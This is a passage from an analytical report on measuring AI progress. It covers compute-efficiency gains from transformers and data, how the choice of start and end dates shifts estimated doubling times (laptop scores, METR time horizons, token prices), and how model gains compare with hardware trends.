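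A second gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute better between parameters and training text. An influential 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues assigned too much of any extra compute to parameters, and DeepMind's Chinchilla research corrected it in 2022. The two rules nearly agree for small runs, so the correction matters only for large ones.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the study uses as a typical large training run of 2023, the estimated gains since 2012 are:

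- 352x from moving from LSTMs to transformers
- 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6x from everything else in the calculation

Multiplying these factors before rounding gives a total gain of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20x. Between those two compute levels, the gain grows by an average of 2.3x for each tenfold increase in compute.

The yearly rate of improvement depends on how fast training budgets grow and which architecture is the baseline. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1x a year, so the measured advantage over an LSTM would grow by roughly two-thirds each year even if nobody invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate 63% a year for modern mixture-of-experts transformers compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series of models has a constant 2x advantage.

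### Is small-scale progress slower than Moore's law?

Gundlach and colleagues point out that algorithms improved 20x in about a decade for small training runs, less than the 32x that Moore's law gives in ten years. Hardware may therefore have improved faster than algorithms for these runs. The usual claim is the opposite, based on comparing a 22,000x gain from algorithms with the same 32x.

The result could easily change, however, because the 20x leaves out two kinds of progress that the researchers considered too uncertain. Adding their estimate of 1.68x for better tokenisation would raise the total to about 34x, level with Moore's law. Also adding the full 3x for better data would raise it to about 100x.

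The large-scale figure is even less certain. The experiments went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM trend by roughly five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small changes in the exponents change the result substantially. An earlier version of the paper, the one Tadepalli cites, put the total at 6,930x, about twice the current figure. The LSTM's exponent could also be too low because researchers have spent far less time learning to scale LSTMs than transformers.

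Even so, the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute seems sound, at least within the range of the experiments. The claim that scale accounts for nearly all of the missing gain is much less certain. Epoch AI notes that models have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale can't easily explain.

### How much of the gain comes from data

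Better training text is the main alternative explanation. Patel and Han (2026) measured its contribution directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections range from pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from a huge copy of the web.

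Researchers trained models with combinations of older and newer data and training recipes, using budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best balance of parameters and text in each case. Errors on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

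Used together, the newest data and recipe reduced the compute required by 1.57x a year, with an interval of 1.49x to 1.65x. Over six years that is about 15x, far less than the 44x from multiplying their separate savings of 12.0x and 3.7x. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects predicts test scores well, but their compute savings overlap heavily, as those of the components did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Someone who already had the 2025 data would have saved only about another 1.25x by adopting the 2025 recipe.

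At this scale, training efficiency has improved by 1.57x a year, which halves the compute needed for a fixed capability every 18 months. That is slightly faster than Moore's law and about the same as the recent growth in computation per dollar for data-centre chips, which is 1.49x a year.

The choice of test probably favours improvements to data. Filtering for educational-looking pages should help with exam questions in English. The Pile, which is rich in code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the Reddit-based collection that preceded it. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text and would otherwise have to be trained on the same good pages many times. Many improvements to recipes were meant to make large runs stable, a benefit that doesn't appear in small experiments.

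Millidge (2025) had argued the same point in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, drawing on the history of the field, including the shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and synthetic text. Millidge thinks changes in method have recently begun to contribute more, citing reinforcement learning, new model designs at DeepSeek and Google, and a new optimiser called Muon. The experiments can't confirm this because none of them includes reinforcement learning.

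The table puts the main estimates in order of speed.

| Estimate | Training runs it describes | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.35x | 28 months |
| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57x | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1x | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | released models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x | 8.4 months |
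| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | most capable recent models | 6x | 4.6 months |

Rates are faster for the larger training runs, as expected if gains grow with scale. But the rows differ in more than scale, since only some include better data and the last covers a period in which reasoning models arrived.

### Small training runs and small models

The slow rate of improvement found in small experiments does not necessarily apply to laptop models, because a model small enough for a laptop can still have a very large training budget. The next table illustrates this with the training compute of models discussed earlier. The last column gives the time one gaming card would need to train each model if it had enough memory and sustained 50 trillion operations a second.

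| Training run | Compute | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Small scale in Gundlach and colleagues | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3 minutes |
| Largest runs by Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.3 days |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10²² FLOP | 48 years |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,200 years |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5,000 years |

Phi-3-mini is small enough for a phone, but Microsoft trained it with about as much compute as the large models of 2023. That is several million times the 10¹⁶ FLOP at which progress may have been slower than Moore's law. The slow rates apply to people who train a model from scratch at home or in a small laboratory, while people who download one benefit from whatever gains large training runs made possible.

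The fast rates don't carry over directly to laptop models either, because a method can save a lot of training compute while improving a small model only slightly. In the worked example for capability density, the error of a model with 4 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens consists of a size term of 0.283 and a data term of 0.051. A method that made every token count double would halve the text needed to train the model to the same error. If the developer still used all 15 trillion tokens, the total error would fall only from 0.334 to 0.326, because most of it comes from the model's size.

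## How the choice of dates changes a doubling time

Many of the rates quoted so far are based on two or three years of data, and some would change a great deal if the series had begun or ended a few months earlier. The laptop series has only five scores, few enough to show by hand how much the dates matter.

### Fitting a line to the logarithms

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calculates its doubling time from the first and last scores alone. The usual alternative is to use every score, by fitting a straight line to their logarithms:

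ln(score) = a + b × t

If a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, its natural logarithm plotted against time is a straight line with slope b, and its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies this method to a database of 298 AI-related series and converts the upper and lower limits of each slope into limits for the doubling time.

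How precisely the data fix the slope depends on how far the points scatter around the line and how widely they are spread in time:

standard error of b = s ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the typical distance of the points from the line and t̄ is the average date. For a large number of points, n, spread evenly over a window of W months, the error is about 3.5 × s ÷ (W × √n). Doubling the window therefore halves the error, as does having four times as many points in the same window.

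Short series also have wider 95% intervals, because a few points give only a rough estimate of the scatter. With five points, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 when there is plenty of data.

### Ten windows in one series

Five snapshots allow ten pairs of start and end dates. This table gives the doubling time in months for each pair, using the scores 10, 16, 14, 33 and 47.

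| Start | To October 2024 | To March 2025 | To October 2025 | To May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 7.4 | 20.6 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| October 2024 | | score falls | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| March 2025 | | | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| October 2025 | | | | 13.7 |

Someone writing in March 2025 would have found laptop models improving only slightly faster than Moore's law. In October, the same person could have reported a doubling every 5.7 months since March.

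Fitting a line to all five scores gives a slope of 0.0645 a month and a doubling time of 10.7 months. This matches the article's figure because the first and last scores lie almost exactly on the line. The scatter s is 0.205 and the square root of Σ(t − t̄)² is 19.0, so the standard error is 0.0107. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.030 to 0.099, which gives a doubling time of 7.0 to 22.8 months.

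Taken at face value, the scores show growth that narrowly beats the 24-month doubling time of Moore's law. Growth may have been "more than twice as fast", as claimed, but five scores don't establish this, because it requires a doubling time below 12 months and the interval extends far beyond that.

The central estimate depends less on the choice of dates than the table might suggest. It is 10.6 months without the first snapshot and 10.9 months without the last. But with only four points, both intervals are wide enough to include no growth.

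An error in a score matters most at the ends of the series. If the first score had been 20 instead of 10, the fitted doubling time would be 16 months instead of 10.7. Doubling the March 2025 score, which is near the middle, would raise it only to 11.1 months.

### Records are not independent

The interval of 7.0 to 22.8 months assumes that each score deviates from the trend independently of the others. This is doubtful because a record stands until another model beats it, so one unusually good release can raise several snapshots in a row.

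To see how much this matters, we can make the opposite assumption, that each score builds on the last and the changes between snapshots are independent (a random walk with drift). The estimated doubling time is still 10.7 months, but the 95% interval now runs from a declining score to a doubling every 4.2 months. Under this assumption, narrowing the interval would require a longer period, not more snapshots within the same two years. The truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions, but five scores are too few to determine where.

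As with the densing law, using only records can make a trend look more certain than it is. Correcting the article's March 2025 entry from 14 to the standing record of 16 barely changes the doubling time, which becomes 10.8 months, but it narrows the ordinary interval to between 7.9 and 17.2 months. The interval narrows because keeping the best score so far removes the only fall in the series. The correction is right for tracking the best available model, but it adds no evidence about how steadily models improve.

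If the pace and scatter stayed the same, two more years of snapshots would give nine scores over four years and narrow the ordinary interval to between about 9 and 13 months. But the index can't record that pace for two more years, because the score would have to pass 200 and the index stops at 100.

### Three start dates for one trend

Doubling times from longer series also depend on the choice of dates. METR has data going back to 2019 on time horizons, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three start dates, using both its original set of 170 tasks and a new set of 228. The table gives confidence intervals in brackets where METR reports them.

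| Models from | Original tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9x |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The shortest window gives by far the most dramatic result. It rests on fewer than eleven models, and METR gives no interval for it.

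Random error may not be the whole explanation, because progress could also have sped up. If it did, the line from 2019 averages a slow period and a fast one, and understates the current rate. A long window reduces random error but requires assuming that the rate stayed the same. Shortening the window to allow for a recent change increases the random error, so no choice of dates avoids both problems.

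The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The doubling times for the two longer windows have changed little since then. Poleg, whose chart uses METR's results up to April 2026, lists them as 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

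In a post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains why the long trend is more reliable than any single value in it. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the other end of the series, GPT-2's horizon could be half a second or three seconds without much effect on the slope, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. The laptop score rose only 4.7-fold, so a twofold error in its first value would account for nearly half of the rise on a log scale.

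### One extra month of prices

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much a single month can change a rate. It estimates how the listed price per token of hosted models has changed, after adjusting for capability. Its index covers models of all kinds and falls much more slowly than the prices in *The Price of Progress*, which follows only the best deals.

| Period | Fall in log price per year | Halving time |
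|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 16 months |
| February 2025 to July 2026 | 0.43 | 19 months |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 0.73 | 11 months |

The first version of the paper used the longest period and reported a fall of 0.73. Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived pages. Almost none of the July listings reappeared in August under the same source, and the median price change was zero for the 203 models priced in both months. The revised version, from November 2026, therefore treats the August drop as an effect of changing the source and ends the main series in July.

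That decision looks right, but Zhu made it after seeing the August result and overrode a rule set beforehand. The paper discloses this and still reports the longer period. Readers need that disclosure to judge whether the change of dates was justified.

Even the main estimate has a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89, or a halving time of nine months to more than six years.

Zhu's estimates show the price of a completed task rising or falling depending on how many months each regression covers. Zhu runs a regression on a fixed number of months, then moves the period forward by one month and repeats it. The log price rises by 0.79 a year with 7-month periods but falls by 0.48 a year with 13-month periods.

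The two estimates don't show that the trend reversed. Both intervals include zero, and the estimates cover different periods, one starting in September 2025 and the other in March 2026, because a longer regression needs more months of data to produce its first result. Both also use token counts that Artificial Analysis measured only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu has withdrawn the first version's result on task prices and concludes that the data can't distinguish a rise from a fall.

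### Ending a series after a jump

The record score stays flat for months, then jumps when a better model is released. In the article's entries, the best laptop score was still 16 at the end of July 2025, which gives a doubling time of 22 months since May 2024. On August 5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which raised the best score to 33 and shortened the doubling time over almost the same 15 months to 8.7 months.

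The published series ends in May 2026, about three weeks after the releases that caused its second jump. People tend to write about progress just after an impressive release, so published series probably end after a jump more often than chance would explain. Calculating each series's doubling time twice, once ending just after the last record and once ending just before the next, would show the size of this effect.

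Prices also fell unevenly. Half of the total fall in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025. The September drop came entirely from new releases, mostly the cheapest versions of GPT-5, while models already on sale hardly changed in price. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. A rate of 0.51 a year is correct as an average over the 18 months, but it doesn't describe either 2025 or 2026 well.

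### One-off steps and steady growth

Some jumps come from a new kind of model, and a smooth line through them mixes a one-time gain with continuing progress. The clearest example is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI fits separate lines to the 13 reasoning models and the 10 non-reasoning models that set records on its capabilities index.

On September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at about 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. After that date, the reasoning line rises by 14 points a year. A straight line from the first record in the data (March 2023) to the last (June 2026) would rise by 11 points a year, which matches neither line's rate.

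The size of the step is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two lines overlap on that date. The distinction between the step and the steeper slope still matters for forecasts, because a developer can add reasoning to a model only once, whereas the steeper slope may continue.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) suggest in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's steady exponential is really two S-shaped curves multiplied together, one for the underlying models and one for reasoning. As the first levelled off, growth in the second kept the overall trend going. In their fit, progress in the underlying models began to slow in November 2024, and progress in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026.

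Ge and colleagues also fit a single S-shaped curve to the same data, which end in November 2025, and find that growth had already begun to slow in June 2025. Their curve has a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential. But they measure the error in the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, so the few latest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the comparison. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

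Later results are strong evidence against the single curve. An S-shaped curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling when growth starts to slow. If that happened around June 2025, when METR's original estimates for new models were about 100 minutes, the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, or 7 hours if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public.

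The idea of two curves is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues present it as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and a product of S-curves can look exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that the early part of a single S-curve also looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

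### Tests that run out of hard questions

Tests are often least accurate at the end of a series. METR's task set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In March, METR (2026) examined how much its results for the strongest models depended on the analysis. It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

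In one check, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its performance. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between 9 and 12 hours is about 54 days of progress. That hardly matters over seven years, but it is almost a third of the time between two models released six months apart.

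Errors in the task lengths also tend to inflate the latest models' time horizons. METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and has estimated the rest. Some tasks will be among the longest partly because someone overestimated their length. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

A very low starting score, like the laptop series' 10, causes similar trouble at the other end.

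### Two years of models and decades of chips

Moore's law describes an average over several decades, including fast and slow periods. Comparing it with two years of model scores means comparing a long-run average with a short period that was picked out because it looked striking. Hardware progress can look just as uneven over two years, since laptop memory also increases in steps.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* charts two such series together. The size of the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU halved every 3.3 months, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 5.1. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every 22.7 months, with an interval of 18.6 to 29.2. The first estimate uses five models from two years, and the second uses twelve chips from eight years.

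The narrow interval for model size accounts only for scatter around the line, not for a poor choice of starting model. Starting with Chinchilla instead of PaLM gives a halving time of about six months, which is outside the interval.

Using the same dates for models and hardware is better, even if that leaves only two or three generations of hardware. If the hardware trend takes ten years to become visible, the model trend should either cover ten years or come with a warning that it may not last.

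### Reporting a rate from a short series

A useful report would start with the dated scores, so that readers could try other start and end dates. It would explain why the series starts and ends where it does, preferably with dates chosen before anyone saw the result. Along with the fitted rate, it would give the number of points, the uncertainty interval, the independence assumption behind that interval, and the results without the first and last points. If the series includes only record-setting models, the report should state this and also show how ordinary releases performed.

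A series can fit the line well and still leave its doubling time uncertain. The economic paper kept series with an R² of at least 0.5, a positive doubling time, a positive interval, and an interval narrower than twice the doubling time. The laptop series, with an R² of 0.92, would pass all four tests, but its data are compatible with anything from a doubling every seven months to one nearly as slow as Moore's law.

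For a series this short, the rise itself is often more informative than the rate. The five snapshots show that the best score rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, mostly in two jumps. Expressing that rise as a doubling time suggests a steady process, which the snapshots can't support.

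## Expressing model gains and hardware gains in the same units

Benchmark scores and transistor counts have no common unit. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares how quickly each doubles, but that comparison can't show how much extra hardware would have benefited a laptop owner as much as the score's rise from 10 to 47.

One way to convert a model gain into hardware is to estimate how much more hardware an older family of models would have needed to reach the new score. Researchers can make this estimate from the scaling law of a family built by one recipe at several sizes. The result is a hardware-equivalent gain, a multiple such as 10x that can be compared with the growth of memory or computation. The scaling law has to stay fixed at one date, because updating it with newer models would hide their progress.

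Capability density can be used to express model gains in terms of memory. A model with a density of 3.3 matches an older-style model with 3.3 times as many parameters, which would need 3.3 times the memory at the same precision. If memory doubled every two years, it would take 3.4 years to grow that much. At the rate memory has actually grown on top gaming cards, it would take more than nine years.

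### A worked conversion

The same method works for training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a scaling law based on DeepMind's Chinchilla research:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and C is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. With 10²³ FLOP, the loss is 1.99, or 0.29 above the floor.

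Suppose a newer recipe reaches a loss of 1.90 with the same compute. To match it, the older recipe would have to cut the part above the floor from 0.29 to 0.20:

gain = (0.29 ÷ 0.20)^(1 ÷ 0.155) ≈ 11x

An elevenfold gain is 3.5 doublings, or seven years of Moore's law. But this result depends heavily on the older curve. The next table holds both losses fixed and changes one constant at a time.

| Older curve | Hardware-equivalent gain | Years of Moore's law |
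|---|---|---|
| As above | 11x | 7 |
| Floor of 1.6 | 5.6x | 5 |
| Floor of 1.8 | 66x | 12 |
| Exponent of 0.093 | 57x | 12 |
| Exponent of 0.057 | 730x | 19 |

Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponent of 0.093 for transformers in their training experiments, and the exponent of 0.057 comes from the 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues. The studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, so the two exponents don't estimate the same quantity. Converting a score into hardware still requires choosing a curve, and that choice can affect the result more than the progress being measured.

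Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. If the largest older model used 10²³ FLOP, the elevenfold figure is for a training run that nobody tried. In the comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the measured gain is up to 29x, but extrapolation raises it to about 77x at 2017 compute levels and 352x at 2023 levels. A new model whose loss fell below the older curve's floor would have no hardware equivalent.

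The measured gain also depends on which loss is held fixed. Suppose the older recipe has an exponent of 0.12 and the newer one 0.155. The older recipe would need 23 times as much compute to reach the new loss, a gain of 23x, while the newer recipe could reach the old loss with an eleventh of the compute, a gain of 11x.

### Combining the densing law with Moore's law

Once both gains are multiples of the same quantity, they can be combined. The effective size of the largest model that fits on a chip is its capability density times its actual number of parameters. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so the combined doubling time T is

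1 ÷ T = 1 ÷ T(models) + 1 ÷ T(hardware)

Xiao and colleagues used this to join the densing law to a trend in chips. Their rounded slope of 0.007 a day means that density doubles every 99 days. For hardware they used Epoch AI's finding that computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, or 767 days. Together these give 88 days. (The unrounded slope of 0.0073 would give 84 or 85.)

Hardware's share of the growth is 88 ÷ 767, or about 11%. With the later estimate that density doubles every 3.5 months, the combined doubling time is 94 days and hardware's share is 12%.

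However, memory limits the size of model a machine can hold, so computation per dollar is the wrong hardware trend for this purpose. The table keeps the 99-day doubling time for density but uses a different hardware trend.

| Hardware trend | Hardware doubles in | Combined doubling time | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 2.1 years | 88 days | 11% |
| Memory of local machines, 2012 to 2025 | 1.9 years | 86 days | 13% |
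| Memory of the top gaming card | 5.4 years | 94 days | 5% |
| Memory of the largest MacBook Pro since late 2023 | no growth | 99 days | none |
| RTX 5090 memory per dollar, January 2025 to September 2026 | halves in 15 months | 126 days | negative |

The 1.9-year figure comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who report that the memory of local machines grew about 126-fold over those 13 years. Much of that growth came from a one-time switch to unified memory, which lets the graphics processor use the whole computer's memory.

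Even the most generous hardware trend barely changes the combined time. If density really doubles about every three months, as the densing law predicts, almost any chip trend will be small by comparison. The 11% therefore depends mainly on the densing law, and that law's problems with benchmarks and longer training affect it too.

### Hardware's share in other studies

The same calculation works for any study that splits its gain into a factor for models, m, and a factor for hardware, h:

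hardware's share = ln h ÷ (ln h + ln m)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a share of 50% means that hardware accounted for half the doublings. For intelligence per watt, h is 1.7 and m is 3.1, so hardware's share is 32%.

| Study | Quantity measured | Period | Models, per year | Hardware, per year | Total, per year | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | effective parameters per chip of fixed price | 2023 to 2024 | 12.9x | 1.4x | 17.9x | 11% |
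| *The Price of Progress*, open models | price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 2024 to 2025 | 3.2x | 1.4x | 4.6x | 23% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | accuracy per watt | 2023 to 2025 | 1.8x | 1.3x | 2.3x | 32% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | training cost of a fixed loss | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x | 1.4x | 3.0x | 32% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10¹⁶ FLOP | training cost of a fixed loss | about ten years | 1.35x | 1.4x | 1.9x | 54% |
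| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | accuracy per joule | 16 months | 2.3x | 3.8x | 8.7x | 61% |

The shares range from 11% to 61% because the gain from models varies, from 1.35x a year for small training runs to almost 13x for capability density. Hardware improves by 1.3x to 1.4x a year in five of the six rows.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these studies did not measure hardware themselves. The first two rows use chip trends from Epoch AI, and both training rows use Moore's law. Only Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured power on actual machines. Their 32% would have been about 7% if the M4 Max had drawn 268 W, as it did in their separate test on terminal tasks, instead of 171 W.

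Accuracy per joule is the exception because it also includes the energy that faster chips save by finishing sooner. That row seems to describe data-centre chips, so its 61% is weak evidence about laptops.

In the price study, taking the hardware gain as 1.3x a year instead of 1.43x lowers hardware's share of the price decline from 23% to 17%. The choice of models affects the share far more. Across all open models, not just the best deals, prices fell more slowly than hardware improved, so hardware's share exceeds 100%.

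The laptop series has no row because its score cannot be split this way. Converting it would require scores for several sizes of one 2024 model family on the same version of the index. Even then, the family's scores might level off below 47, in which case better hardware could not raise them to that level.

### Why a fixed laptop does not mean fixed hardware

All these shares treat models and hardware as separate causes. But even when the laptop stays the same, some of the gain from better models may come from hardware, because the data centres where developers made those models also changed.

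The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1x a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Over the two years of the laptop series, that would be a 17-fold increase. If computation per dollar improved by 49% a year, cheaper computation would account for a factor of about 2.2 and higher spending for the remaining factor of 7.6. Both improve the model that a laptop owner downloads, although neither is an improvement in method.

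A study of density counts this extra training compute as model progress. In the worked example, training on 15 times as much text accounts for about 60% of the doublings needed to reach a density of 3.3.

Methods that save more compute in larger training runs make the split even harder. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total savings of 20x for small runs and 3,360x for large ones, a 168-fold difference. That difference depends on both the new methods and the larger runs, so there is no correct way to assign it to one or the other. They estimate that scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithmic gain at 2023 compute levels.

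Hardware also contributes to small models through distillation. The small model may run on a laptop, but someone first had to train a larger teacher model and run it to produce the training examples.

Qwen2.5 32B gained 15 points on the Intelligence Index when DeepSeek turned it into a distilled reasoning model, which gives a rough idea of how much distillation can add. Not all of the gain came from the teacher model, because the new model also writes much longer answers. Isolating the teacher's contribution would require training the same Qwen model to reason without a teacher.

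Prices are weaker evidence. *The Price of Progress* lists greater use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons why prices fell faster for high scores than for low ones. If that is right, some of the fastest price falls depend on having expensive teacher models to distill from.

Xiao and colleagues tested compressed models in 2024 and found that using a teacher model doesn't guarantee a good small model. But the models they tested came before distilled reasoning models became widespread, so the results don't settle how much teacher models contributed to the performance of the laptop models of 2025 and 2026.

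Forecasters shouldn't assume that laptop models would keep improving at the same rate if data centres stopped growing. Developers would still find better methods, but they would have less compute for long training runs and fewer new large models to use as teachers for small ones.

### A theory of cheap models catching up

*Meek Models* concludes that, over many years, a developer whose budget never grows falls behind for a while and then almost catches up, because extra compute lowers the loss by less and less.

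The paper starts both developers with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, and makes these assumptions:

- Hardware gives 1.4x as much computation per dollar each year.
- Better algorithms make that computation go 2.8x as far each year, and everyone has access to them.
- The frontier developer also spends 3.57x as much each year, while the other developer's budget stays at $1,000.
- Both train on the same kind of text, and their losses follow the scaling law in the worked conversion.

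The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9x a year, and the frontier developer's grows 14x. These are the losses that follow:

| Years | Frontier spending ÷ fixed budget | Fixed-budget loss | Frontier loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 113 billion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

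The gap peaks after 3.3 years. By year 10, the frontier developer is spending $336 million for less than half of its former lead. By year 20, it would have to spend $113 trillion, so the assumed growth in spending must end well before then. Gundlach and colleagues find that slowing or stopping this growth changes their results little because the returns are already small.

With the exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years instead of three, so the prediction that the gap will eventually close is more reliable than any estimate of when.

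The paper's evidence is mixed. Among hosted models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens, the best MMLU-Pro score quickly approached the best score of any model. But when the researchers grouped models by parameter count, the gap to the best model overall looked constant or seemed to widen. For models with 7 billion parameters, the theory predicts that the gap will peak around 2027, while in the price data it was largest in 2023 and 2024.

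The theory also fits laptops less well than its title suggests, because developers of laptop models do not have fixed budgets. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini with about 750 times the compute that the $1,000 buys at the start. A laptop's memory is fixed instead, which also fixes the model's size at a given precision.

The scaling law in *Meek Models* assumes that developers make their models larger as compute grows. If the size can't grow, one part of the loss stays the same however long the developer trains, as in the density example. Better methods could reduce that part, but *Meek Models* cites earlier work by Ho and colleagues, which found that parameter efficiency had improved about ten times more slowly than data efficiency. If that finding still holds, a laptop's limited memory could keep its models some distance behind the frontier even after low-budget training had caught up.

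In the paper's separate calculation for people who only run models, the gap closes much faster. The calculation assumes that the effective size of the model someone can run at a fixed price per token grows 9x each year. That figure comes from hosted prices, so it does not apply to a machine whose owner can't add memory.

### Small differences in loss and long tasks

A gap of 0.09 in loss means little until someone says what the models can or can't do. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a plain-language brief on the theory, predicts that users will find it increasingly difficult to tell cheap models from the best ones. The formula in *Meek Models* is less comforting. An ideal observer, accepting a 5% chance of error, would need about

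2.65 ÷ gap in loss

tokens of ordinary text to tell which model predicts it better. That is 30 tokens in year 10 and 220 in year 20, or less than a page. People are far from ideal observers, so the brief may still be right about casual use, but the models would not be equivalent.

Long tasks are where a small difference is likely to matter most. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the argument with a simple calculation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a task made of many steps, all of which the model must get right. If it gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

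H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, makes the possible task ten times as long. Task length can therefore still grow exponentially when progress on a test of single steps seems to be levelling off.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the theory of cheap models. It shows that if a measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the scores of a cheap model and a frontier model must converge in the long run. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Three of the paper's five researchers also wrote *Meek Models*.

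Task length has no upper limit. If errors per step are proportional to the part of the loss above the floor, task length is inversely proportional to that part. By the figures in the previous table, the frontier model could handle tasks 1.9 times as long as the cheap model in year 3.3, 7 times as long in year 10 and 52 times as long in year 20. Between years 3.3 and 20, the gap in loss shrinks from 0.20 to 0.01, so the two models converge in loss while they diverge in task length.

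Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, with an exponent of about 0.155, halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If spending grows as assumed, the frontier model's error halves relative to the cheap model's about every three and a half years.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult. Real models can notice and fix their mistakes, which would let them complete longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also finds that a model's accuracy per step changes over a long task. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies in which task length rises as a power of training compute, as the argument requires. However, some of those results use task lengths estimated from benchmark scores instead of measured ones.

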